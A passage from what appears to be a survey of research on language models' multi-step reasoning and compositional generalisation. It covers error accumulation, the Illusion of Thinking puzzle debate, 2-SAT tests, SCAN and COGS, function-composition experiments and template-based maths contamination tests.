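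Accumulating errors therefore do not set a hard limit on systems that contain language models. The result is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone, because the designers split up the task and the system kept track of the disks. Voting also relies on errors being fairly independent, since more votes will not correct the mistake if a model misreads a certain position every time.

Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without intermediate steps.

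Sinha and colleagues then edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, although the score depended only on whether the latest update was right. Accuracy still fell somewhat when the record had no errors, so the length of the text mattered too. Earlier errors probably reduce accuracy because next-token training rewards continuing a text in the same style, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more. Larger models were no less prone to this effect of earlier errors, but recent reasoning models were not affected.

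Reasoning models could also carry out far more steps within a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on the same base, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Because models from roughly the same period differ this much, it would be rash to treat any particular length as a limit of the transformer.

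Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that $p^t$ fits real accuracy curves badly, and they propose a different account. Tiny inaccuracies in attention add up over a long text and push the model's final vector away from where it should be. The model outputs a wrong token once the deviation passes a threshold. Because the text consists of many similar tokens, such as digits, the inaccuracies tend to point the same way, and the typical deviation grows in proportion to the length $c$ of the task. The predicted accuracy is

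$$a(c)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\int_0^{q/(2rc^2)}t^{\,q/2-1}e^{-t}\,dt$$

where $r$ is a noise rate and $q$ is the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. (The gamma function $\Gamma$ only scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.) For $q=2$ this simplifies to $a(c)=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With $r=1/10{,}000$, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Independent errors that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% and 40% at the other two lengths. So accuracy stays high for longer under this model and then falls more steeply, which makes an apparent collapse even less surprising.

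Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi and dynamic programming, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted most of the data well, deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. They present it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses or that transformers can't compose functions. The alternative is serious, but the good fit doesn't establish the mechanism. A version with uncorrelated inaccuracies fits about as well, and they preferred theirs because its values of $q$ were easier to interpret. They also saw some signs that models switch between inconsistent methods in tasks like arithmetic, which looks more like Dziri and colleagues' explanation.

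### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary, and a simulator checked every move. One was the Tower of Hanoi. The others were:

- Checkers Jumping, in which $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers swap sides on a row with one empty space. They can only move forward, by sliding into the space or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. This takes $(N+1)^2-1$ moves.
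- River Crossing, in which $N$ actors and their $N$ agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. As *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) points out, the length of the solution has no single formula, because it depends on the boat as well as on $N$.
- Blocks World, in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks by moving the top ones. The number of moves grows in proportion to the number of blocks.

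Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles the reasoning models were ahead, and on large ones both scored zero. Much of this pattern would appear for any two models with different error rates per step. In the table above, the more accurate model is far ahead at nine disks, while at fifteen neither would have any chance. Different error rates per step don't explain the advantage of ordinary models on small puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues explain it by noting that the reasoning models often reached the right solution early in their written reasoning and then went on to explore wrong ones.

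The reasoning models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, up to about the point where their accuracy collapsed. Surprisingly, they then used fewer, although they had plenty of their token budget left. The drop was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how far reasoning can scale.

Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. They found this surprising because finding a method should take more work than following one. Sinha and colleagues argue that models already know the method for the Tower of Hanoi, because they follow it correctly for many moves before going wrong. If so, supplying the method can't help much, and the models fail at execution rather than planning. *LEAD*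 (2026), a later study of the same two puzzles, also supplies the strategy but has the model write the new position after every move, which lets researchers distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in keeping track of the pieces. Shojaee and colleagues required only a list of moves, so a wrong move could have had either cause.

A constant small error rate can't explain the results on all four puzzles, however. Models collapsed on Checkers Jumping with $N=4$, which takes 24 moves, and on River Crossing with $N=3$, which takes 11. A success rate of 5% would require an error rate of about 12% per move over 24 moves, and about 24% per move over 11. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. The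 next move may also be harder to find in River Crossing, where the player has to look ahead, than in the Tower of Hanoi, where a short rule gives every move.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and replications

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to the news site The Decoder, Lawsen has since said that the paper was a joke, not a genuine rebuttal, and that it is full of errors. Its objections still need answers because some are correct and other people have raised them too.

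One objection concerned the length of the output. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the $2^N-1$ moves for $N$ disks take about $10(2^N-1)$ tokens. The solution for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) fits within a 64,000-token limit, but the solution for 13 (about 82,000) does not. A model would need over 300,000 tokens for 15 disks, so its failure at that size is not evidence about its reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all sizes above 12. But the models already began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the list takes at most about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes in the corrected version that this is well short of the limit.

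Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first wrong move came early, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so with ten. This is good evidence against a shortage of tokens, but accumulating errors would produce the same pattern. If each move has a 1% chance of error, half of all attempts will contain an error by move 69, however long the full solution is. The team tried to rule out accumulation by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable token. The Tower of Hanoi collapse then came at eight disks instead of nine. This shows that random token choices weren't the cause, but a model can make errors at a steady rate even when it picks tokens without randomness.

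Another objection was that many of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three, nobody can get six or more pairs across, yet the original experiment included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. That was a clear mistake, and the revised paper uses only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Its defence is that most models had already failed at three pairs.

Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, repeated part of the Tower of Hanoi experiment and found that, from nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed the wrong moves. The token count fell because the model was no longer working through the moves. This explanation seems more convincing than an inherent limit on thinking, at least for Claude, although it doesn't account for the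 errors at seven and eight disks.

In a small number of trials, Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, likewise blame the collapse on artefacts of the experiment and on the lack of tools. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. Chan answers that a person would also make mistakes in a list of 1,023 moves, and would sensibly write a program instead. Part of this dispute is about the word "reasoning". The same model can write a correct program, which is evidence that it can state the procedure, perhaps from memory, and still get the list wrong, which shows that it can't reliably carry the procedure out unaided.

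Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested several of these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, so output length could no longer matter. The model still did badly with about eight or more disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) comes to a similar conclusion from tests with a 30,000-token limit that no answer reached. Output limits therefore explain the failures on the largest puzzles but not the size at which failures begin.

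When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of the model take turns, performance got worse, with problems starting at only four disks, a puzzle that can be solved in 15 moves. In most trials the copies made only legal moves but shifted disks back and forth without finishing, so accumulated errors in individual moves can't explain the failure. The copies had apparently stopped following the overall plan.

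Results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which required up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with the two-person boat, the setting in which the earlier models had failed at three pairs. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings work. The length of the solution was a poor guide to difficulty here, and the collapse at three pairs was specific to certain reasoning models.

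*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles, including Sudoku, graph colouring and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but often fell by more than 50% beyond a threshold that differed by task. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, so the thresholds are probably out of date.

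Utsho and colleagues expect a model that follows an algorithm to get worse gradually as problems get longer, and they treat an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching. This inference doesn't hold for the Tower of Hanoi, where their estimate of success is $p^{2^n-1}$. As the table above shows, that estimate drops abruptly for any model that makes occasional mistakes. They also define the threshold as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and every declining curve has such a point. Their finding that gains on one family of puzzles did not carry over to others is better evidence that a model's methods are tied to particular tasks.

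### Satisfiability problems with checkable answers

All these puzzles require a complete solution, which a model is very unlikely to guess, whereas the answer to a yes-or-no question is easy to guess. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, measured the difference on seven open-weight models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. The task was 2-SAT, in which a problem consists of clauses of the form "this or that", and the question is whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes all the clauses true.

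Suppose a host has four conditions for a party:

- Ann stays at home or Bo comes.
- Ann stays at home or Bo stays at home.
- Ann comes or Cy comes.
- Ann comes or Cy stays at home.

A 2-SAT problem is unsatisfiable exactly when it contains a loop that leads from a statement to its opposite and back again. For example, if Ann comes to a party, Bo has to come, but if Bo comes, Ann has to stay at home. If Ann stays at home, Cy has to come, but if Cy comes, Ann has to come. No guest list satisfies all four rules. Computers can find such loops quickly, and researchers can make them as long as they like.

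Es-sebbani and colleagues generated several families of problems, some with loops and some with solutions. When a model answered "satisfiable", it also had to give a value for every variable, and a program checked these values against the clauses. One family combines clauses that are all true if everyone comes, clauses about other people that are all true if everyone stays at home, and a single clause that links the two groups. Every problem in this family has a solution. The table gives the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers, followed by the percentage of valid solutions:

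| Clauses | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 / 37 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 50 | 98 / 13 | 100 / 62 | 100 / 83 |
| 100 | 100 / 2 | 92 / 23 | 100 / 53 |
| 200 | 98 / 0 | 93 / 17 | 73 / 23 |

Llama has the best yes-or-no score at 200 clauses, although it found no valid solutions. Its score reflects a tendency to answer "satisfiable", which it did for 88% of the problems that had no solution. The stronger models show a smaller gap between yes-or-no accuracy and finding solutions. At 100 clauses, GPT-OSS got every yes-or-no answer right but found a valid solution for only about half of the problems. The test did not require a proof for the answer "unsatisfiable", such as the loop itself, so correct answers of that kind are weaker evidence than valid solutions.

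Each figure is based on ten formulas in six wordings. Answers that ran past the output limit counted as wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus often exceeded the limit, so part of its decline may again be due to the length of its answers rather than faulty logic.

Adding clauses to a problem adds text as well as steps. To separate the two effects, Es-sebbani and colleagues added filler clauses about new variables, which have no bearing on the rest of the problem. The filler significantly lowered accuracy on all three families of solvable problems in this test, so some of the apparent difficulty with long procedures may be difficulty with long inputs. Input length did not explain all of the difficulty, because in one of these families a small core problem with filler could be easier than a larger core problem with the same total number of clauses. Models also gained very little from repetition. A set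 of 50 clauses followed by a copy of itself with new names was about as hard as 100 different clauses, and the models rarely reused their work from the first 50.

The order of the clauses also made a significant difference, although it doesn't affect the answer. Six fixed sentence patterns, about teams, locked doors and so on, gave similar results. But when a language model rewrote each clause as a short paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points at comparable sizes. Models could still recover the clauses from the stories when explicitly prompted to.

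## Experiments that withhold combinations during training

When a commercial model solves or fails a puzzle, outsiders rarely know which parts of the solution were in its training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training their own models, which are tiny by current standards, on data they know exactly. They show a model every part of a task but only some of the combinations, then test it on the combinations they left out.

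### SCAN and COGS

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that a network has to translate into actions. For example, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which dominated language processing before transformers. The best network, trained on a random 80% of the commands, translated 99.8% of the rest correctly.

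The results were very different when Lake and Baroni withheld combinations systematically. In one experiment, the training data contained "jump" only as a command on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every kind of combination. The best network got 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right, whereas a person who knew "jump" and "walk twice" would presumably understand "jump twice" without having seen it. In the same experiment with "turn left", accuracy was 90.3%, apparently because the action LTURN also occurs in the output for commands such as "walk left", so the network had seen how it fits into longer sequences. Adding eight longer "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy on the rest to 38%, and adding 32 raised it to 88%.

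*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. The "jump" result also depended on SCAN's small number of verbs. Moisio and colleagues report that when Patel and colleagues later added more verbs to the training data, transformers scored nearly perfectly.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English, which a model has to translate into logical formulas that record who did what to whom. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in the training data, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but as an object in the test, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Small transformers and recurrent networks scored 96–99% on new sentences of familiar kinds, but only 16–35% across 21 kinds of withheld combination. Accuracy also varied between training runs that differed only in random seed, with a standard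 deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points, so a single run does not reliably show what an architecture can learn.

Familiar words in new roles were easier for these models than new sentence structures. One of the structural tests uses phrases such as "the cake on the plate", which are always objects in training and always subjects in the test. *ReCOGS* (2023) traces part of the difficulty to incidental details of the formulas rather than to composition itself. COGS numbers each thing by its position in the sentence, so in training a noun followed by a phrase like "on the plate" never had the low numbers typical of subjects. Moisio and colleagues recount that breaking up this pattern, by adding filler words such as "um" and changing the word order, raised accuracy from 0% to 20.5%.

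### Chains of functions

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, replaced sentences with functions on strings of six symbols so that they could count the possible combinations. Most of the functions were lookup tables that swap each symbol for another. A prompt named five functions to apply in turn. Each position had four functions of its own, plus the "identity", which leaves the string unchanged, so there were $5^5=3{,}125$ combinations. If any of the 21 functions can take any position, there are $21^5$, or about 4 million.

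Step-by-step models, which learn to write out the string after every function, handled nearly all 3,125 combinations after training on 30 to 100 of them. Models that had practised only one function at a time, with identity functions in the other positions, could not combine the functions. When functions appeared outside their usual positions, models succeeded on only some of the 4 million combinations, even if the training data included 100 examples of this kind.

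Direct models, which learn to output only the final string, failed on new combinations of lookup tables even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125. They did learn to combine one lookup table with one rearrangement of the string, and training on 250 of the 625 possible pairs was enough for them to handle the rest. Ramesh and colleagues speculate that this is easier because a lookup table changes which symbols are in the string, while a rearrangement changes only their order.

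The likely reason for the gap between the two types of model is where the computation has to happen. A step-by-step model applies one function, writes down the result and starts again, so it needs to learn each function only once. A direct model has to apply all the functions in a single pass through its layers. To compute F and then G, it needs F in an earlier layer than G, and to compute G and then F it needs them the other way round. It would have to learn several copies of each function, and training gives it little reason to do so unless the data contain most of the combinations. (These transformers had 12 layers, so the lower bound on function composition in a single layer does not explain their failure.)

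### Composition equivalence

Other experiments had found direct models that generalised well. Pruthi and colleagues argue that the results conflict because many supposedly new combinations don't require a new function.

Take three of their functions on strings of letters. "Filter" keeps only the vowels, "mode" returns the most frequent letter (the alphabetically first one if there is a tie), and "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order. A prompt can list them in six different orders, but these amount to only two functions. Sorting never changes which letter is most frequent, and a single letter is already sorted, so it makes no difference where "sort" stands. The only thing that matters is whether "filter" comes before "mode":

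- With "filter" first, the result is the most frequent vowel. For "tattoo", that is "o".
- With "mode" first, the result is the most frequent letter if it is a vowel, and otherwise nothing. For "tattoo", the most frequent letter is "t", so nothing is left.

A direct model trained on "sort, filter, mode" has already learned the function it needs for "filter, sort, mode" and only has to attach it to an unfamiliar list of names. Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences $F$ and $F'$ composition equivalent over a set of inputs $S$ if $F(x)=F'(x)$ for every $x$ in $S$. The set matters because some sequences agree on only some inputs. For "banana", both functions above return "a".

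They built two sets of functions to measure the effect. The "uniform" set consists of six random lookup tables. In a check on 1,000 random strings, no two sequences of these tables did the same thing. The "diverse" set contains sort, filter, mode, "shift" (which moves each letter one place along the alphabet), "concatenate" (which joins two strings) and "union" (which joins them and drops repeated letters). Many sequences of these functions are equivalent, some exactly and some partially.

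Pruthi and colleagues first split the sequences at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. On the uniform set, direct models scored exactly zero on new sequences, whether these had two functions or six. When they padded the same sequences with identities, direct models became almost perfect. "A, identity, B" does the same as "A, B, identity", and a random split usually puts some versions of each sequence on both sides. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect with and without the padding. Ramesh and colleagues had also padded their sequences with identities, which may be one reason their direct models appeared to do slightly better than zero.

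For the diverse set, the researchers had to find the equivalences themselves. They ran all 720 orders of the six functions on 1,000 strings and linked any two orders that gave the same output at least 1% of the time. Orders connected by such links, directly or through others, formed an equivalence class. There were 14 classes. In one version of the test, every class went entirely to the training side or entirely to the test side. In the other versions, the researchers swapped about half the members of some classes across the divide. This let them set the proportion of test sequences that had an equivalent in the training data:

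| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of direct models | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

Fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3-1B, a small pre-trained language model from Google, showed the same trend, as did a 12-layer version of the researchers' own transformer on random splits. An equivalent in the training data was necessary for success on a test sequence but not always enough. If every test sequence with an equivalent had a 78% chance of success, accuracy at 50% sharing would be about 39%, but it was 10%. Pruthi and colleagues found that models did worse on small classes, which have few training examples.

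The direct models may not have learned much about how the functions interact. In one class, the sequences end with "union" and then "concatenate", so a model could recognise the class from the last two names alone.

The results depend heavily on how strictly one defines equivalence. When Pruthi and colleagues linked only sequences that agreed on at least 95% of strings, direct models scored 84% on a split that supposedly had no shared classes. They attributed this to partial equivalences that the stricter rule had missed. For example, the two functions in the example above are in the same class under the 1% rule but unrelated under the 95% rule. They agree on at least a third of random strings of six different letters, so a model that confuses them still gets many answers right.

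The 1% rule, however, leaves only test sequences that behave unlike the training sequences on nearly every input, so it can't show how direct models handle functions that are only slightly new. Still, the zero scores on lookup tables did not depend on a threshold, and they are strong evidence that these models do not chain functions they have learned separately. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should count a combination as unseen only if its overall mapping from input to output is new.

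### Module coverage

Step-by-step models have a weakness of their own. They depend on module coverage, meaning how fully the training data shows each function in the positions and pairings that appear in the test. Pruthi and colleagues measure the shift in positions by

$$D_{\text{pos}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{f}P_{\text{test}}(f\text{ at }j)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{test}}(f\text{ at }j)}{P_{\text{train}}(f\text{ at }j)}$$

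where $k$ is the number of functions in a sequence and $P(f\text{ at }j)$ is the share of sequences that have function $f$ in position $j$. Suppose that only "sort" and "shift" ever come first. If each does so half the time in both training and test, the first position adds nothing to the sum. If "sort" comes first in 90% of training sequences but only 10% of test sequences, the position adds $0.8\ln 9\approx1.76$. If a function takes a position in the test that it never took in training, the measure becomes infinite. A similar formula compares how often each pair of functions appears side by side.

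Accuracy fell steadily as the position measure rose, for both direct and step-by-step models. Step-by-step models that encoded absolute positions were more sensitive to this measure than those that encoded distances between tokens. Unfamiliar pairings did less harm on the uniform set, where accuracy dropped only when some pairs were missing from training altogether.

Skewed sampling also left fewer distinct sequences in the training data, in one case 50 instead of 360, and this alone could have lowered accuracy. The researchers therefore trained more models on equally small sets without the skew. Coverage still had a significant effect, although the effect was smaller than before on the diverse set.

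Coverage also helps explain why step-by-step models trained on sequences of one length did well only on similar lengths. Shorter sequences were padded with more identity functions, which changed how often each function appeared in each position. This may also help explain the failures on longer problems, since a model may have learned every step and still fail if its training never included some of them so late in a sequence.

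Composition equivalence can also mislead step-by-step models. On the diverse set, they sometimes wrote wrong intermediate strings before giving the right final answer, so they must have reached it another way. On the uniform set, the steps and the answer were right or wrong together. A correct final answer therefore does not prove that the model used the steps it wrote.

### Equivalent programs in LiveCodeBench

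Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in a pre-trained model and real code. They used LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that includes the task of predicting a program's output. It contains several people's solutions to the same problem, which compute the same function in different ways. The researchers picked nine functions with six solutions each and fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three different training sets. The first left out all nine functions, the second included four of the six solutions for five of the functions, and the third included four of the six solutions for all nine.

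Fine-tuning substantially improved accuracy on the remaining solutions when the model had trained on other solutions for the same functions, but only slightly for functions it had not trained on. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not simply recognising names. The effect varied by function. The model did reasonably well on distanceTraveled only after training on other solutions for it, but improved on minLength without such training, possibly because the training data contained similar functions under other names.

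The case study suggests that a benchmark with several solutions per problem can overstate how well a model reasons about new code. The case study is weaker evidence than the experiments on strings because the researchers could not control coverage, length or order, and some solutions used entirely different libraries. They do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the gains. All their experiments concern functions applied one after another, and nobody knows yet whether the findings extend to nested or branching structures.

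### Scale and variety

Other studies have made models compose successfully by changing the amount or kind of training data. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that increasing the data and the size of the network was enough, provided that the training data sufficiently covered the space of tasks. They used multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers and lack attention, so the result may not carry over. The coverage condition is consistent with what Pruthi and colleagues found.

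More data of the same kind may not help, however. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the quantity and diversity of vision models' training data separately, and found that generalisation depended on how many different concepts and combinations of concepts the data contained.

Moisio and colleagues tested this idea on language by returning to the COGS phrases that are objects in training and subjects in the test. The original data contain only three kinds of noun phrase: simple ones such as "a cat", names, and phrases such as "a cat on a mat". A transformer has little evidence that these are interchangeable, so Moisio and colleagues added other kinds of noun phrase, while still never showing the tested kind as a subject. Each row of this table includes the additions in the rows above it:

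| Training data | Accuracy on the withheld combination |
|---|---|
| Original three kinds, enlarged to match the biggest set | 1.7% |
| Phrases such as "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, such as "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

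The first row shows that extra sentences with the old structures did not help. Adding verb tenses, which varies the data but not the noun phrases, made little difference either. The gain seems to come specifically from variety among phrases that can fill the same slot. This complicates the findings on module coverage, because here the models placed a phrase correctly in a position where they had never seen it. Perhaps a model does not need direct examples if it has seen enough other phrases in both positions.

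Moisio and colleagues then created 120 versions of SCAN with different numbers of verbs, patterns for verb phrases and patterns that combine several phrases. Accuracy on a withheld item rose from 0–3% to between 60% and 90% as the number of other items of its type grew. It rose about as quickly for structures as for words. Kim and Linzen had found structures harder, but their COGS dataset has about 400 nouns and only three kinds of noun phrase, which could explain the difference.

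More varied training data only partly solves the problem. On SLOG, a successor to COGS with more structural tests, variety and changes to the format of the formulas together raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%, but accuracy on one type of test barely rose above zero. More variety also leaves fewer examples of each item if the dataset stays the same size. In the versions of SCAN with the most verbs, adding 90 patterns for verb phrases lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%.

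### Hiding the intermediate states

Experiments can also keep the data the same and change the training task. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds of 1,024 states, with actions that lead from one state to another. In one world, "left" and "right" undo each other, so a model that learns that "left" leads from state 2 to state 1 could infer that "right" leads from 1 to 2. Detkov and Thomson withheld 5% of such facts, all of which followed from the training data and the rule of the world.

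The researchers compared two kinds of training on the same two-action paths. In next-state training, the model is given the state that the first action leads to before it predicts the result of the second. In compositional training, it is given only the starting state and the two actions, so it has to infer the state in between. With next-state training, the models learned every fact in the training data but did no better than chance on the withheld facts, and larger transformers and longer training did not help. Compositional training raised accuracy on the withheld facts to 96% on average, across four architectures and three types of rule: two actions undo each other, two actions have the same effect in either order, or one action equals two others in sequence.

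With either method, no model learned a fourth type of rule, in which repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start. The models failed even when the training paths were long enough to show the full loop.

Detkov and Thomson found similar gains in models that predict the view in a virtual house after a movement, and in pre-trained language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. The language models learned facts about the families of renamed people. After training on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", they got about 1% of withheld facts about grandparents right. After training on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", they got 73% right. The second wording nearly states the answer, so the gain may overstate how much the models inferred. In the artificial worlds, leaving out all paths of this helpful kind lowered accuracy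 from 92% to 50%, still far above chance.

The language models did not learn to infer that Dana is Ines's child from either wording, probably because a parent can have several children, so "Ines's child" could also refer to someone else. In an artificial family tree where every parent had exactly one child, a transformer inferred 99% of the withheld relations. With only a 10% chance of a second child, accuracy dropped to 63%.

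Models also had trouble with facts that depend on other inferred facts. Detkov and Thomson define the proof depth of a fact as the fewest rounds of inference needed to derive it from the training data. After training on two-action paths, a transformer recovered 95% of facts at depth 1, 49% at depth 2, 15% at depth 3 and 5% at depth 4. Training on four-action paths raised accuracy at depth 2 to 95%, but accuracy at the greatest depths levelled off at around 20%.

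Hiding the intermediate states helped in Detkov and Thomson's experiment, whereas Ramesh and colleagues and Pruthi and colleagues found that models did much better when they learned to write them out. These findings are compatible because the tasks differed. Ramesh's and Pruthi's teams asked models to carry out a new sequence of known functions, and written steps reduce this to one familiar operation at a time. Detkov and Thomson asked models to infer an unknown step from known ones. If the current state is always visible, the model can memorise each transition separately without having to relate one action to another.

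### Inside the networks

Ramesh and colleagues examined how their step-by-step models combined functions. In a one-layer model, attention went mainly to the next function's name and the symbol it had to act on. They also decoded the vectors inside models of different sizes after each stage of processing. Accuracy jumped after the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, and rarely improved after attention. Attention apparently selects the function and the feed-forward layers apply it. This procedure is reusable, which explains why so few training combinations were enough.

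Direct models have to carry out the whole chain of steps within their layers. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, using pairs of facts such as who sang a song and whom that singer married. After training long past memorisation, their transformers looked up the first fact in the lower layers and the second in the upper layers. They could form new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations during training, but not of facts that had appeared only individually. Training had not required the network to store those facts in the upper layers, where it performs the second step. This agrees with the argument that a direct model needs copies of each function at several depths.

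Induction heads are a more general example of two layers working in combination. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, so after "A B … A" the model predicts "B". They rely on a head in an earlier layer that gives each token information about the one before it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2025) links this interaction between layers to success on out-of-distribution inputs and proposes that the layers pass information through a shared part of the vector space.

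Networks that generalise may also represent the parts of a task separately. When the networks of Redhardt and colleagues generalised, a linear calculation could recover the task's components from their internal vectors. In image generators, a measure based on this idea correlated with failures to combine known concepts. In vision models, training on more combinations led to vectors in which concepts combine by addition. But Moisio and colleagues cite several studies in which networks had compositional representations and still failed to generalise.

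An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, try to measure how compositional a network's vectors are. Let $\Phi(e)$ be the vector for an expression $e$, such as "jump". If the network represents phrases compositionally, some fixed operation $\star$ should produce the vector for a phrase from the vectors for its parts. The homomorphism error is the average distance $d$ between the two:

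$$\text{HE}=\mathbb{E}\left[d\big(\Phi(e_1\circ e_2),\ \Phi(e_1)\star\Phi(e_2)\big)\right]$$

An and Du trained small transformers on commands like those in SCAN, with up to 15 meaningless words inserted at random. As the number of these words increased, the error for phrases such as "jump twice" rose and accuracy on longer, clean commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve based on the error accounted for 73% of the variation in average accuracy between noise levels. Adding the error to the training objective, so that the network learned to keep it small, improved accuracy slightly but significantly ($p=0.023$).

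The measure probably does not capture composition. An and Du define the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice". An operation that receives both vectors can calculate their average exactly, whatever the network has learned about the phrase. The penalty did improve accuracy, but it may have done so another way, such as by making the vectors for individual words more stable when meaningless words surround them.

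## Tests that rewrite known maths problems

Outsiders can't withhold combinations from a commercial model's training data, but they can change published problems and compare the model's accuracy on the old and new versions. A fall in accuracy may be a sign of contamination, meaning that test problems or close copies of them were in the training data. But the new versions may also be harder or faulty, or the fall may be due to chance. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall in the best-known test of this kind is related to reasoning.

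### From a problem to a template

A researcher turns a problem into a template by replacing its names and numbers with variables and writing the answer as a formula. The library problem could become "A library shelf holds $x$ books. Readers borrow $y$ and later return $z$ of them", with the answer $x-y+z$. The template also needs conditions, here $z\le y\le x$, because readers can't borrow books that aren't there or return books they never took. Any values that meet the conditions give a template variant. For example, $x=52$, $y=20$ and $z=8$ give a variant with the answer 40.

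A variant usually has a different answer from the original, but the same steps lead to it, so a memorised answer is no help. A fall in accuracy can still have several causes, and they should leave different traces:

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Chance | The gap shrinks or reverses with another sample of problems |
| Harder arithmetic | Errors concentrate in variants with large numbers, and disappear when a program does the calculation |
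| Memorised answers | The gap appears only for problems in the training data, and wrong answers often match the original answer |
| Memorised methods | Variants that keep the method cause little trouble, but those that need a different one do |
| Faulty variants | Errors cluster in variants whose text doesn't match the listed answer |

### GSM-Symbolic

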